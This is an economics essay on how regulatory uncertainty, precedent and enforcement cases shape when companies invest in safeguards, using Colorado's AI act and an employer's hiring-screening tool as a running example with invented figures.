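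Holburn (2012) compares Texas and Ontario in more detail. Texas adopted a mandate in 1999 and had far exceeded its 2015 target by 2010. Ontario set a target in 2003 to meet by 2010 and barely got halfway. Holburn argues that higher regulatory risk in Ontario was one reason, though a comparison of two places cannot rule out other causes. Colorado has already replaced one AI act before it took effect, so companies there may respond less to the new act than they would to the same text in a state with a steadier regulatory record.

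### Companies that did not wait

Wang reaches a very different conclusion in *Waiting or Acting*, published in *Management Science*. Polluting companies in the United States responded to uncertainty about environmental rules by increasing green innovation and research and development, and by releasing fewer toxic chemicals.

Wang measures uncertainty with an index that counts how many articles in eight newspapers contain words for uncertainty, the environment and government policy. The sample covers 2000 to 2020 and links public companies to their reports of toxic releases. Something else, such as the state of the economy, might affect both the index and innovation, so Wang also uses the part of the index that can be predicted from political polarization in House votes on the environment. Wang separately examines companies with power plants affected by the Affordable Clean Energy rule, which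 the EPA proposed in 2018 without a numerical emissions standard.

The effect on patents is modest. In one of Wang's online-appendix estimates, a one-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty goes with about 4 percent more green patents the next year and 7 percent more the year after. Estimates based on House votes are also positive, between 0.02 and 0.08 standard deviations. The value of the extra patents is less clear. They also drew more citations under the first method, but the tests based on House votes show no significant rise in citations or economic value.

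Wang's results may conflict with Dorsey's largely because patents and scrubbers are different kinds of spending. Wang favors a "growth options" explanation, in which research gives a company more ways to respond to whatever rule arrives. Those options are worth more when the future is uncertain, whereas installing a scrubber gives up the option to wait. Wang's appendix fits this explanation, since companies were not significantly more likely to modify their equipment when uncertainty rose.

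An earlier paper, *Climate Policy Uncertainty and Firm Pollutant Emissions* (Wang, 2022), suggests that heavily polluting companies may instead have been reacting to tougher enforcement, because they were more likely to face EPA penalties in years when the index was high. The fall in emissions was also smaller at companies short of money. *Pollution Abatement Investment under Financial Frictions and Policy Uncertainty* (2023) likewise finds that such companies invest less in pollution control, especially when rules are uncertain.

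The theory in Wang's 2022 paper deserves less weight than the data. Its conclusion that uncertainty lowers the point at which a company should adopt pollution controls depends on a formula that multiplies the cost by β/(1 + β). That factor is always below one, so the company would invest before the benefits covered the cost. But the paper starts from Pindyck's conditions, which give β/(β − 1), a factor that rises with uncertainty.

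Other studies of the same question disagree with Wang. Gavriilidis, who built the newspaper index, worked on one of them with Känzig and other colleagues. Their paper, *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (2026), reports that investment and research both fall more at companies with greater exposure to climate change, the opposite of Wang's finding on research. Palikhe, Schaur and Sims (2024), in *Environmental Policy Uncertainty*, built their own newspaper measure and found lower investment in industries sensitive to environmental policy. There is therefore fairly good evidence that doubt delays heavy investment, but its effect on research is unsettled.

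In a study of Chinese companies, *Constraining or Enabling Green Management and Technological Innovation*, Niu, Teirlinck and colleagues (2025) found that uncertainty increased innovation in how companies manage their environmental impact but had a more limited effect on technological innovation. This may be the most relevant result for AI deployers, whose safeguards consist largely of procedures and staff. But one study is weak evidence, and Yi, Hu and Yang note in *Climate policy uncertainty, environmental regulation, and corporate green innovation* that earlier research on specific industries had not settled whether such uncertainty drives green innovation or hinders it.

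### What managers said

Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty: A Reason to Postpone Investments? Not Necessarily*, asked German power generators about their investments under the European Union's emissions trading system, whose future rules were still unclear. The study found companies that invested despite this uncertainty. Some did so to secure resources that would give them an advantage over competitors. Others wanted to use resources they already had, or to relieve pressure from politicians and the public.

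The first of these reasons fits the waiting model, since Stokey's model implies that a generator has less to gain by waiting if it might lose something scarce to a rival. Political pressure is harder to fit into the model, because it makes delay harmful to the generator even if no rule ever arrives.

Interviews can reveal motives that investment data don't show, but managers may later give better reasons for a decision than they had at the time. Interviews also can't show what the same companies would have spent under settled rules. A power company that built one plant despite the uncertainty might have built two without it, in which case Hoffmann and colleagues and the waiting model would both be right.

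Companies that adopt a cleaner technology early may influence the rule. *Green Technology Development and Adoption* (Wang, Cho and Scheller-Wolf, 2021) models a regulator that is more likely to tighten a standard when more companies have already adopted the technology voluntarily. The stricter standard helps those companies, because their rivals must then catch up.

### How fear of exclusion brings investment forward

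*Stepwise Investment in Circular Plastics Under the Presence of Policy Uncertainty* (De Weerdt, Compernolle and colleagues, 2021) models a manufacturer that expects a law requiring recycled material in its products. The manufacturer knows the required share but not when the law will take effect. Recycled plastic reduces its profit, so it would rather start late. But once the law takes effect, it can sell only in proportion to how much of the required share it has reached, so it earns nothing if it has not started using recycled material.

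The law arrives when public pressure reaches a threshold that the company does not know. Each time pressure hits a new high without bringing the law, the company learns that the threshold is higher than that. It can then relax until pressure exceeds that high.

If the company could make the whole change in one step, it would always wait for the law and invest that day. De Weerdt and colleagues assume instead that it needs two steps with a minimum gap between them, because staff must learn to handle recycled material. Suppose it earns $1,000,000 a year, the law will require 30 percent recycled material, and using only recycled material would cut profit by 20 percent. The first step takes the company to 10 percent, and the second must come at least a year later. These figures are invented:

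- With the first step done and no law yet, it earns $980,000 a year, a loss of $20,000.
- If it takes the first step only when the law arrives, it has a third of the required share and earns about $327,000 that year.
- If it took the first step a year earlier, it can complete the second when the law arrives and earn $940,000.

Excluding the investment itself, starting a year too late costs about $613,000, compared with $20,000 for starting a year too early. De Weerdt and colleagues' study of polyethylene found that companies should take the smaller step first and time it so that the second falls close to the date they expect the law. If the early losses are larger than the losses from partial exclusion, the company should wait for the law.

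The model's result depends heavily on the threat of exclusion, which is harsher than a fine the company may never have to pay. The model also assumes a single seller and certainty about what the law will require. The European Union has since set a 2030 deadline for its recycled-content requirements for packaging, and Plastics Engineering's *Regulation Is Reshaping Investment Decisions in Plastics* (2026) describes companies planning their capital spending around such deadlines.

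The model fits the Denver employer less well than it fits an AI provider whose customers will not buy without evidence of testing, because the employer can keep hiring whatever happens to its screening tool. The employer may still need two steps, since it has to find out what data its vendor can supply and train reviewers before it can run a proper review process. It can start this preparation at low cost before the final rule arrives.

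### From scrubbers to AI controls

The waiting model applies almost ideally to a $160 million scrubber bolted to one power plant. It applies much less well to most of a deployer's safeguards. An employer can cancel log storage or give a reviewer other work, so it risks less by starting early. Logging and human review are more like low-sulfur coal, which costs little to start using and which a plant can stop buying. The closest equivalent to a scrubber would be a large compliance system built for one law and one software product.

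AI controls also go out of date faster. A scrubber can run for decades, but a bias test describes one version of a tool and may reveal little about the next. A test bought in 2026 is weak preparation for a rule that starts in 2028, so a company interested only in that rule is better off waiting. But if nearly all of a test's value comes in its first year, a company that waits gives up most of that value, and the decision depends mostly on whether the test is worth its price this year. Knowing how to run a test stays useful for longer, because the company can use the same staff and methods on the next version.

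The coal plants had a financial reason to act early that deployers mostly lack. Even before the new rule began, they needed a permit for every ton of sulfur dioxide, and monitors in the plants recorded what they emitted. Waiting therefore cost them money, and the cost rose as soon as the EPA announced the rule. An employer that postpones a bias test pays nothing for each qualified applicant its tool rejects unless someone brings a claim, and often nobody measures the errors. Deployers could therefore wait longer than the coal plants did, even though their safeguards cost far less.

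## Learning from companies that go first

A coal plant's decision about a scrubber had no effect on when the court would rule. But the Denver employer is waiting partly to learn whether other employers start offering human review, what their lawyers have concluded, and what happens to the ones the attorney general pursues. Those employers may be watching one another too, and if each waits for someone else to act, that information may never come.

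### Why everyone may wait

Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, built a model of this problem. The companies in it do not compete. Each company's profit depends only on its own decision and on conditions that affect all of them, so a company cares what the others do only because their actions reveal what they know. As Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper set it out, the game runs like this:

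1. Some of the N companies find an opportunity to invest. Each company knows only whether it has one itself.
2. Opportunities are more common when conditions are good, so the investment is worth more if many companies have one.
3. In each period, every company with an opportunity sees who has invested so far, then invests or waits. Waiting one period multiplies its profit by a discount factor below one.

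This example uses two companies and invented figures. The investment costs $600,000 and returns $1,000,000 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. Good and bad conditions are equally likely at the start. A company finds an opportunity to invest 70 percent of the time in good conditions and 30 percent of the time in bad ones. A company that has found one therefore puts the chance of good conditions at 70 percent, which gives it an expected profit of $100,000 from investing at once.

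If that company knew that the other one also had an opportunity, it would raise its estimate of the chance of good conditions to about 84 percent and its expected profit to about $245,000. If it knew that the other had none, it would expect to lose $100,000 and would not invest. But it can learn about the other's opportunity only by watching whether the other company invests.

Let the discount factor be 0.9. If the other company were sure to invest whenever it could, waiting would be worth about $128,000, so waiting would be better than investing. If the other company were sure to wait, there would be nothing to see, and investing at once would be better. When both companies follow the same strategy, the only equilibrium is for each to invest at once with a probability λ that makes waiting exactly as good as investing:

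100,000 = 0.9 × 142,000 × λ

The $142,000 is the profit of $245,000 multiplied by the 58 percent chance that the other company has an opportunity. This gives a λ of about 0.78.

Each company's expected profit is then $100,000, the same as if neither could see the other, because the loss from delay cancels out the gain from learning. When both have an opportunity, there is about a 5 percent chance that neither invests in the first period. Each then takes the other's inaction as a bad sign, expects to lose about $20,000 by investing, and never invests, though both would have invested if they had told each other what they knew.

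The companies would do better together if they agreed on who invests first. If one always invested immediately and the other always watched, the first would still expect $100,000 and the second about $128,000. Kirpalani and Madsen (2023), in *Strategic investment evaluation*, let two firms also choose how quickly to gather information, and also find that total payoffs are highest when the firms behave differently. Agreeing is difficult because each company would rather be the one that watches.

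A larger industry doesn't solve the problem, because each company becomes less likely to go first as the number of companies grows, and the expected number of early movers levels off. In Chamley and Gale's model, a large industry goes through a phase in which almost no company invests, followed by either a surge or a collapse. If the companies are also very patient, they almost never invest in bad conditions, but they sometimes fail to invest in good ones.

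The model applies only to safety spending that other companies can see. An employer that offers human review has to tell rejected applicants about it, which gives rivals a hint of what its lawyers think the law requires, but rivals learn nothing from a private bias test. Companies can also learn from how a decision turns out, as in the game in *Who goes first* (Wagner, 2018), where agents with different information may delay an investment to learn from others. Waiting for a court case is closer to this kind of learning.

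### Who produces a precedent

A court case has to come from somewhere. Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, treat the precedents in an area of law as a stock of capital, which grows when courts decide new cases and loses value as circumstances change:

Lₜ = Iₜ₋₁ + (1 − d)Lₜ₋₁

L is the stock of precedents, I is what courts added to it in the previous period, and d is the rate of depreciation. Companies can learn from the stock which conduct brings sanctions and how large those sanctions are. Any number of companies can use a precedent at once, so it is worth more in areas of law that affect more people.

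The litigants who produce a precedent collect almost none of that value, because other companies can rely on the ruling without paying them. Landes and Posner write that unless a litigant expects to face the same issue again, the precedent is "a worthless by-product of dispute resolution".

One argument is that precedents still appear because uncertainty causes litigation. When a statute is new and vague, the two sides of a dispute often disagree about who would win, so they fail to settle and go to court. As rulings accumulate, outcomes become easier to predict and fewer disputes reach a judge.

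This mechanism depends on disputes, and Colorado's AI act will probably produce few of them because it has a cure period, a small enforcement budget and no private lawsuits. Discrimination law is closer to what Landes and Posner describe, because rejected applicants can sue, as they did in *Mobley v. Workday*.

The company that ends up in court is unlikely to be the most careful one. If an employer tests its hiring tool, keeps logs and rereads rejected applications, applicants and regulators have less to complain about, and a court may never rule on whether those safeguards were sufficient. An employer that uses the same tool without safeguards is more likely to be taken to court. If it loses, other companies learn that they need some safeguards, which they probably suspected, but not how much would have been enough. They would learn more from a case against an employer whose safeguards were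 borderline.

Unclear rules can also affect which companies enter a field. In *Stuck in translation*, a study of views on digital health, some participants argued that pharmaceutical companies' restraint was leaving more of the field to start-ups with less stringent processes. Participants also suggested that many innovators launch products without contacting regulators. These are opinions, some from an industry with a stake in the matter. But if AI hiring tools follow the same pattern, the first cases will mostly involve companies that took little care.

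The two ways of waiting therefore have opposite effects on the supply of precedents. If every employer leaves its tool switched off until the law is clear, no disputes arise for courts to rule on. Disputes become more likely if employers switch their tools on and postpone only the safeguards, but then much of the harm involved in clarifying the law falls on applicants whom the tools wrongly reject.

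Courts' decisions also affect which cases they see next. Parameswaran (2018), in *Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law*, models a court that does not know the ideal rule but can learn about it from cases. In the model, the law eventually settles because nobody has a reason to make legally controversial choices any more. Suppose a court approved a process in which a recruiter spends ten minutes on each rejected application. Employers might all copy it, and then no court would find out whether five minutes would have been as fair, or whether ten was too short.

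Sometimes one side would rather avoid a ruling. In the model in *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants* (Parameswaran and Samuel, 2025), clarifying the law usually benefits defendants. Plaintiffs, including regulators, therefore have a reason to settle or drop claims even when litigation costs them nothing. This reason is strongest for regulators that care most about the long run. A defendant that cares about the long run may instead create a test case. If the model is right, Landes and Posner were too optimistic, because a vague law can stay vague when the agency enforcing it prefers it vague.

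A company that waits for settled law may also find that court rulings don't settle it. In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) traced the economic loss rule, which limits lawsuits over purely financial harm, through 461 state appellate decisions in construction disputes from 1970 to 2005. The law never converged on a stable rule, and it developed differently from state to state.

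Landes and Posner explain that a single decision usually creates a very narrow rule, and that narrow precedents tend to lose their value sooner. In their sample of 658 federal appeals decisions from 1974 and 1975, the cited decisions from courts other than the Supreme Court were about ten years old on average, but only about four years old in civil rights cases. Part of that gap reflects how quickly courts were issuing new civil rights rulings rather than how quickly old ones lost value. Still, a ruling about one version of a screening tool would be narrow, so it would probably lose its value quickly.

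### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose N companies would each gain v from a ruling, and any one of them can obtain it for all of them by paying c, which is less than v. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma.

If every company pays with the same probability q, a company that pays gets v − c for certain. A company that doesn't pay gets v unless all the others also refuse, which happens with probability (1 − q)^(N−1). In equilibrium the two choices must be equally good, so:

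(1 − q)^(N−1) = c/v

The chance that nobody pays is (1 − q)^N, which equals (c/v)^(N/(N−1)). The table shows how it changes with the number of companies.

| Companies | Chance that a given company pays, if c/v = 0.2 | Chance that nobody pays, if c/v = 0.2 | Chance that nobody pays, if c/v = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 76% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 78% |
| 50 | 3% | 19% | 80% |

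Adding companies makes a ruling less likely, even though more of them would benefit from it. If a ruling is worth $500,000 to each of ten companies and costs $100,000, each can expect to gain $400,000, or $4 million in total. If they had appointed one company to pay, the total would have been $4.9 million. Most of the $900,000 difference comes from cases where no company pays, and the rest from cases where several do.

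If a ruling costs more than it is worth to any single company, no company will pay for it. If it cost $1 million, each of the ten companies would refuse to pay, although together they would gain $5 million. A trade association could fix this by charging each member $100,000, if it could stop companies from leaving to avoid the fee.

Unequal stakes can also lead some companies to go first. Landes and Posner give railroads defending injury suits and the government bringing antitrust cases as examples of litigants who care about precedent, because both expect to face the same issues again. Among AI companies, a provider with hundreds of customers has more to gain from a ruling on its tool than any one customer does. The AI company xAI is already paying for a lawsuit that could delay Colorado's act for every deployer.

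An important limitation of the model is that a company can't get a ruling just by paying for it. It may have to wait until someone sues it, and if it loses, it faces a penalty and bad publicity on top of its legal fees. For a typical deployer, c could easily exceed v.

### Getting answers from the regulator

A regulator can supply the missing information without waiting for anyone to break the law. It can publish free guidance or issue advisory opinions, which answer a company's question about something it plans to do. One company still has to request an opinion before the others can learn from it, and that company may not want to describe its plans to the agency that could later penalize it. But asking is much cheaper than being sued. If asking cut the cost of volunteering in the ten-company example from $100,000 to $10,000, the chance that nobody volunteers would fall from 17 percent to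 about 1 percent.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed for a limited time. The company learns how the regulator interprets the rules, and the regulator learns how the product works. Advisory opinions and sandboxes help companies that come later only if the regulator publishes what it learned. A sandbox that tests a hiring tool on real applicants also exposes them to the tool's errors, so it needs its own safeguards.

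Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, measured the disadvantage of going first and the effect of guidance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers, before anyone can sell them. It sorts these devices into narrow categories called product codes. Stern compared the first device in each code with later ones, using data on 847 approved devices in 249 codes from applications filed between 1977 and 2007. The comparison accounted for the year, the type of device, the company's experience with the FDA and whether the device qualified for faster review.

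The first device spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than the first one submitted after its approval. Later entrants faced no significant extra delay. Stern estimates that the first device's delay cost at least $6.7 million, over 7 percent of the roughly $94 million it takes to bring such a device to market. The published article, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports the same delay.

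New drugs showed the opposite pattern, with later entrants waiting slightly longer. Stern attributes the difference to the FDA's requirements, which are well defined for drugs but often unclear for devices. If this is right, going first is a disadvantage mainly when the regulator's requirements are unclear.

Another test supports that explanation. Stern separated heart devices that used unfamiliar technology from those that were merely first in a new product code. For example, the FDA might already have approved several similar pacemakers before giving a new design its own code. Being first in a code still added 5 to 7 months, and once Stern accounted for that, unfamiliar technology made no significant difference.

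Stern then looked at four guidance documents in which the FDA set out how it would judge certain heart devices. Review times fell after each one. In case the FDA had picked unusual devices, Stern matched each application to two similar ones in codes without guidance. This comparison gave an estimate that guidance cut review by 6.1 months, or about 41 percent. Other methods gave reductions of 8 to 10 months. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size, since only 15 applications came after the guidance and the FDA's reviewers were also gaining experience.

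The FDA published its criteria for drug-coated stents in 2008, too late to help the first companies, five of which had already applied and four of which had won approval. Device makers had to approach the regulator, so one of them always had to go first. But an employer in Colorado can use a screening tool without approval, and if nobody asks the attorney general what counts as adequate human review, the question may go unanswered until there is a case.

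Going first was also harder for companies with less money. In Stern's heart-device data, small, independent firms made up 7 to 17 percent of the pioneers and 14 to 23 percent of the followers, depending on the definition. The gap is weakly significant under two of the three definitions and not significant under the third.

### When a rival might get there first

The pioneers in Stern's study were compensated for the delay with an average of 3.8 years alone in the market before the FDA approved a second device. Chamley and Gale's model leaves out this kind of reward, which can be large enough to make a company go first instead of waiting.

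*The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) models two firms deciding when to invest. The first to invest gains a larger share of the market, and the second learns from the first one's experience. Each firm rushes to invest first if market share matters more, and tries to outwait the other if the information matters more.

Fear of a rival also lowers the payoff a company should demand before investing. According to *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*, this threshold lies between the break-even point and the threshold for a company with no rivals, depending on what the company believes about its competitors' costs. In the earlier example, a company with no rivals should wait for a payoff of $2.00 per dollar of cost, but a company with rivals might invest at $1.50 or even close to $1.00.

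*Irreversible investment, real options, and competition* (Bulan, Mayer and Somerville, 2009) found this effect among property developers. The study covered 1,214 condominium developments built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998, and estimated how the chance of starting a project changed with the volatility of local condominium prices. It separated market-wide volatility from volatility specific to the local area, and counted the potential competitors near each site.

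A one-standard-deviation rise in local volatility made developers 13 percent less likely to build, about the same effect as a 9 percent fall in prices. But the effect shrank as the number of nearby competitors rose, and it almost vanished for the 5 percent of units with the most competition.

The option theory explains that pattern, because a developer that waits may lose buyers to a nearby competitor. A dislike of risk could also make developers delay in uncertain times, and many in Vancouver were small local firms that could not insure themselves against a fall in prices. But disliking risk gives them no obvious reason to stop delaying when competitors are nearby, so the pattern helps to rule out this simpler explanation. Bulan and colleagues studied uncertain prices, though, which a developer can watch every month, while a company may wait years for a court to interpret a statute.

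Early safety spending brings a similar advantage only if customers notice it and care about it. A screening software provider may win contracts by showing test results that its rivals can't match, especially if large employers refuse to buy without them. The Denver employer has less to gain, because applicants rarely know how an employer tests its software, and someone who needs a job may apply anyway.

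Early spending can also influence the standard. Colorado requires human review only where it is commercially reasonable, and if several mid-sized employers already offer it, another employer of that size will struggle to argue that it costs too much. The early employers benefit if their rivals then have to bear the same cost, as in the model by Wang, Cho and Scheller-Wolf. The strategy can fail if lawmakers adopt different requirements, as they did when Colorado replaced its earlier act.

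Competition may also speed up deployment rather than spending on safety. An employer that fears losing good candidates to faster rivals has a reason to start using its screening tool early, but not to test it first. The Vancouver results would then predict that companies deploy quickly, before safeguards are in place, and that other companies learn from some of those deployments.

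## What one enforcement case tells other companies

Suppose the Colorado attorney general wins a $2 million penalty over one of those hasty deployments, against a bank that never reviewed the applications its software rejected. The Denver employer has not been penalized or accused of anything. If it behaves differently afterwards, it does so because the case changed what it believes about the law or the regulator.

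Economists usually start from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968 that treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice between costs and benefits. A person offends if the expected payoff is better than what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. If Y is the income from the offense, q the probability of punishment, f the size of the punishment in dollars and U the value the offender puts on money, the expected payoff is:

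EU = qU(Y − f) + (1 − q)U(Y)

Raising either q or f makes the offense less attractive. If a company cares only about the average outcome, only the product of the two matters, so a 5 percent chance of a $10 million penalty is equivalent to a 50 percent chance of a $1 million one, because both cost $500,000 on average. A company that dislikes risk will worry more about the rare, large penalty, and one that likes risk will worry more about the frequent, small one.

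Police and courts cost money, while a larger fine costs almost nothing to impose. If offenders are neutral toward risk or dislike it, the cheapest policy in Becker's model is therefore to punish very few of them, with enormous fines. In practice, judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is that heavy, and a company can't pay more than it owns.

The standard model also assumes that a company already knows q and f, in which case the bank's penalty would not be news. The Denver employer has to guess, and the case could change its mind about three things:

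- **How likely enforcement is.** In the two-year example, this changes p, the chance that the company will face a strict rule.
- **How much enforcement costs.** This includes the penalty, the lawyers and whatever the regulator orders the company to do. It changes the cost of defying the rule, which affects timing only if the company might choose to defy it.
- **What counts as adequate care.** This determines which controls the company needs and what they will cost.

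A single case can push these in different directions, for instance by showing that the regulator is active but is satisfied with very little.

### How a case or a quiet year changes the odds

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its regulator is "active" and a 70 percent chance that it is "passive". An active regulator has an 80 percent chance of bringing a visible case within a year. A passive one has a 20 percent chance, since even a reluctant agency may receive a complaint too serious to ignore. The overall chance of a case is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of a belief after a piece of evidence, then yields:

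P(active, given a case) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

P(active, given a year of silence) = 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 0.10

Suppose also that a strict, enforced rule follows with probability 0.8 under an active regulator and 0.1 under a passive one. Before any news, p is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, the figure in the two-year example. If the company faces that example's choice after watching the regulator for a year, its costs look like this:

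| What the company has seen | Chance the regulator is active | Chance of a strict, enforced rule (p) | Cost of waiting | Cost of investing now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.31 | $908,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A case | 0.63 | 0.54 | $1,087,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A year of silence | 0.10 | 0.17 | $798,000 | $1,000,000 |

The case makes investing now the cheaper choice by $87,000. Silence strengthens the argument for waiting, which becomes $202,000 cheaper than investing.

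These results depend on the controls being a single package. If the company could buy them separately, a case might change how much it spends without causing a sudden switch from waiting to investing.

Even with a single package, one case changes the decision only for companies that were already unsure whether the regulator was active. With these figures, that means companies that had put the chance between about 18 and 47 percent. Companies below that range still wait, and those above it would have invested anyway.

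Shimshack and Ward (2005) used the same idea in a study of water pollution, where a fine on one plant may signal that the regulator is willing to penalize others. A case is strong evidence of that willingness only if a passive regulator would have been much less likely than an active one to bring it. Here, an active regulator is four times as likely as a passive one to bring the case. If the ratio were below about 2.1, the case would not change the company's decision.

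### Clearer standards can raise or lower spending

Making enforcement more certain gives a company a reason to spend on safety, but clarifying the standard may not. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), the working paper behind their article *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Calfee and Craswell found that a vague standard can make a company take too little care or too much.

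In their model, x measures how risky the company's conduct is, B(x) is its benefit from that conduct and L(x) is the expected harm to others. F(x) is the probability that a court will hold the company liable, which rises with x. If a liable company must pay for all the harm, its expected benefit is B(x) − F(x)L(x). Let x* be the level of risk that is best for the company and its potential victims taken together. Starting from x*, the company's gain from a little more risk is:

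[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

The first term is the extra harm multiplied by the chance that the company won't have to pay for it, which gives the company a reason to take less care. The second term gives it a reason to take more care, because more risk makes the company more likely to be liable for the whole harm. The company takes too little care if the first term is larger and too much if the second is.

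An invented example shows both results. The Denver employer is deciding how many minutes a reviewer should spend on each rejected application. Ten minutes is best overall because it gives the lowest combined total of review costs and harm to applicants, $105,000 a year. The employer does not know how many minutes a court would require.

| Minutes | Cost of review | Expected harm | Chance of liability, slightly vague standard | Employer's expected cost | Chance of liability, very vague standard | Employer's expected cost |
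| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 120 | 98% | 117.6 | 62% | 74.4 |
| 5 | 20 | 90 | 85% | 96.5 | 56% | **70.4** |
| 10 | 40 | 65 | 50% | 72.5 | 50% | 72.5 |
| 15 | 60 | 50 | 15% | **67.5** | 44% | 82.0 |
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 2% | 80.8 | 38% | 95.2 |

If the standard is slightly vague, going from ten minutes to fifteen cuts the chance of liability from 50 to 15 percent, so the employer pays for fifteen. If it is very vague, the extra minutes barely reduce that chance, so the employer pays for only five.

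Suppose a court rules in another company's case that ten minutes is enough, and everyone expects later courts to agree. The employer will then spend $40,000 a year on review, whichever situation it started in. Its spending falls by a third if it was being cautious and doubles if it was cutting corners. Expected harm to applicants rises by $15,000 a year in the first situation and falls by $25,000 in the second. A ruling can therefore benefit the employer and applicants combined but still leave applicants worse off.

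Both standards in the example are unbiased, meaning a court is as likely to demand too much as too little. Calfee and Craswell point out that the effects of unbiased errors on behavior don't cancel out. A company that dislikes risk will be more inclined to take extra care.

They also correct the common advice to set penalties by dividing the harm by the chance of punishment. Under that rule, a company with a 5 percent chance of punishment would pay twenty times the harm. But if the company must pay for all the harm and can lower its chance of liability by taking more care, that multiplier is too high. Where companies are already too careful, the multiplier should be less than one.

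The incentive to take too much care depends on how courts calculate damages. *Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998) describes an objection from Kahan and Grady, who assume that a liable company pays only for harm that the required care would have prevented. In Kahan's example, the best height for a fence around a cricket ground is ten feet, but the courts wrongly demand eleven. An owner who builds a ten-foot fence pays only for damage from balls that pass between ten and eleven feet, since an eleven-foot fence would not have stopped the higher ones. The extra foot would cost more than that liability, so the owner leaves the fence at ten feet.

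Schwartz suggests that courts may limit damages to the harm that the required care would have prevented when they can identify that harm, and charge for all the harm when they can't. In a hiring case, it would be hard to work out which applicants a longer review would have saved from rejection, so damages may come closer to covering all the harm, as Calfee and Craswell assume. Colorado's AI act instead uses penalties per violation. If the penalty doesn't depend on how much harm a violation does, the employer gains from extra care only if that care makes a penalty less likely.

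Some safeguards are a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to offer human review. Schwartz describes a separate group of models for these choices, in which any legal error discourages compliance because a company that complies may still be punished and one that doesn't may go unpunished. In these models, a clear precedent would raise compliance.

A company may want clearer rules even if they would hardly change its spending. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that more uncertainty may alter a company's effort only slightly while noticeably increasing its risk of trouble with the regulator. They say this is why large corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards, and will even accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear.

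### Cases that teach little

A small fine is weak evidence that a regulator is active, because a passive regulator could easily collect a few to appear active. If a passive regulator had a 50 percent chance of bringing such a case instead of 20 percent, the case would raise the company's estimate of the probability that the regulator is active only from 0.30 to 0.41. Waiting would then cost about $965,000, still less than investing.

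A small fine can also make defiance look cheap. In the earlier example, a company facing a possible $10 million penalty preferred late compliance to defiance once the chance of enforcement passed 8.5 percent. If a case leads the company to expect a penalty closer to $2 million, it prefers late compliance only once that chance passes 42.5 percent.

Settlements often leave out the reasoning that other companies need. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had been settling cases over poor data security for about ten years when it sued the hotel company Wyndham. Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what the law required. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's authority but agreed with part of Wyndham's argument. In a passage quoted by JD Supra, the court found the consent orders from earlier settlements "of little use" for understanding the law's specific requirements, since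 they contained no admission of liability and dealt with future conduct.

But the same court thought the FTC's published materials could still help give notice. According to TeachPrivacy, the court pointed to five earlier FTC cases relevant to Wyndham's security problems. A company trying to learn from a settlement should therefore read the complaint as well as the order. The complaint describes what the other company allegedly did wrong, while the order may contain remedies that the law doesn't require of everyone.

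Companies also learn less from a case when its facts are unusual. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) describes a case against the vice president of a Denver metal-plating company who had allowed illegal discharges into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings in ten years. A plating company that has received two warnings learns very little from this case about its own legal risk.

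If a court overturns a penalty on appeal, companies may end up less worried than they were before the case. They still know the regulator is willing to act, but they have learned that courts may not support it. Suppose a reversal leaves the chance of an active regulator at 0.63 but cuts the chance that an active regulator leads to a strict, enforced rule from 0.8 to 0.3. Then p falls to about 0.23, below the 0.31 the company started with.

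Finally, a case uses up the regulator's time. Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, suggest that managers who think an agency has a fixed budget may see a case against another company as a sign that they are safer, and may feel the "storm has passed" once others have been punished. In Colorado, where the legislature budgeted for less than half of one full-time position, the Denver employer could reasonably think that a long case against a bank would leave nobody free to look at the employer's hiring software.

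### Waiting for the appeal

An enforcement case can make a company more worried and still give it a reason to wait, if an informative ruling is due soon. Suppose that after the case against the bank, the company puts p at 0.54, so it should invest now rather than wait a year. But the bank has appealed, and in three months the court will decide whether the strict rule applies in the second year.

If the company waits for the ruling, it bears $87,500 in losses in the meantime. If the rule is strict, it then builds the controls for $1,000,000, with nine months left and so no need to pay the late-start premium. If the rule is lax, it never builds them, and two years of losses cost it about $668,000 in today's money. Without discounting for the three months, the expected cost is:

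0.54 × 1,087,500 + 0.46 × 668,000 ≈ $895,000

That is about $105,000 less than investing immediately. But at the earlier rate of 100 wrongful rejections a year, about 25 more applicants would lose a fair chance at an interview during the three months.

The calculation assumes that the court will answer the question. If the court might instead decide the appeal on a technicality and leave p unchanged, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a clear answer is above roughly 46 percent. The parties may also settle first. Foley Hoag (2015) reports that Wyndham and the FTC settled four months after their appeals ruling, with no fine or admission of liability, although Wyndham had to accept yearly audits. The appeals ruling remained good law, but companies hoping to learn whether Wyndham's security was adequate never got a decision.

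### What managers remember

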